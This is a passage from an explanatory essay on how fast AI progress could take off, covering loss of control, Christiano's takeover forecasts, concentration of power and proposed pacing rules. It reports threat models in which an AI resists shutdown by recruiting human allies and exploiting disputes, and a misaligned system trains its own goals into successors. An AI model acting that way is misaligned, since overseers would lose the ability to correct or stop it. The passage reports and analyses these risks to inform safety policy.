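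Political decisions are also hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, imagines the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Events in this scenario happen faster without any discontinuity, but people still think and talk at their usual speed.

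Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the damage might be smaller. AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation may delay the technologies that AI invents. AI could also speed up safety research and help governments respond.

People could lose control of AI even if the take-off is gradual. As AI does more of the research, whether over two years or forty, people have fewer opportunities to find problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could also corrupt its successors, for example by training its own goals into them. Small steps offer little protection against this, because each generation could pass on the flaw while appearing only slightly different from the one before.

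A gradual loss of control might not become obvious in time either. Gibbs reports Christiano's concern that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

The third route involves people as well as machines. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. Ord points out that a faster feedback loop widens the gap between the leader and a rival who is a few months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead means having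 about twice as much of it. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the leader would have about 2,000 times as much.

This would not make the leader's AI 2,000 times as intelligent, and the delay might shrink if rivals could copy new methods quickly. But an ordinary lead could still become decisive, even though both sides follow the same smooth curve. A rival who expects this may also be tempted to attack first, so the mere belief that a fast take-off is coming could cause a war.

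Power can also become concentrated slowly. People trying to seize a state have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI gradually takes over those jobs, fewer people will be able to refuse. The AI would have to be able to do the jobs, but this wouldn't require a sudden leap or unusually fast progress.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano began his 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by this he meant AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and even an American president would be as powerless against them as an ordinary person is against the American military. Christiano called the risk over three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes it is lower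 because governments may slow development.

He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These are one well-informed person's judgements. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen.

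Christiano is also the best-known defender of a continuous take-off. He can hold both views because continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to respond to. Weaker systems have come first, as he expected, but he doubts that companies and governments will use the warning well. His old economic forecast is harder to reconcile with his new forecast, because a takeover by late 2029 would probably come before world output had doubled over a four-year period.

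### What each view recommends

If the danger comes in a sudden jump, the important work has to happen before it. Developers would need to know how to give AI the right goals, protect their systems from theft, and test new ones on computers with no connection to the outside world. Monitoring would help less, since the last measurement before the jump might look normal. People who expect a gradual take-off have more reason to rely on measurements and to adjust the rules as AI improves.

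Progress that is continuous but very fast calls for both preparing in advance and responding to evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses early and activate them as evidence comes in, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A country that already had a decisive lead would have much less reason to sign one.

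Chan and colleagues suggest, among other things, requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. They say that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or do not specify what to measure. Ord would add generation times to the reports. He also mentions stronger options, such as limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

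Some of the people building AI now want such limits. IFP, a US think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast.

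At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

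A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, so it rules out singular growth. A 14-day wait would lengthen a 90-day generation by at most 16%, while a 90-day wait could double it. The real effect is smaller because the company can keep doing research with its previous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days inadequate and supposes that a runaway loop might need only six more generations to reach a critical level. In that case, the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks in total.

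The rules also have to cover the right models. In December, a California state senator introduced SB 27, which would require a waiting period and cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but point out that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. This is a loophole because algorithms may be improving so fast that a new model below this limit could do better research than an older, larger one.

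The SAFE AI Act is the federal bill that deals most directly with the pace of progress. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to AI development and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

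A limit on capability growth needs an agreed scale, and companies would have a reason to prefer one that makes their improvements look small. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but counting chips would miss a software-driven explosion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another option, which is to cap the capability of any model a company uses to automate research. This would act directly on the feedback loop, but it still requires a good way to measure capability.

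The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so it places no obligations on anyone. If it became law, only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt dangerous models would apply almost at once, and most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, until mid-2028 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to automate all AI research in 2027 if nobody slows development, so these measures could take effect after the period they are meant to govern.

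National limits also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.
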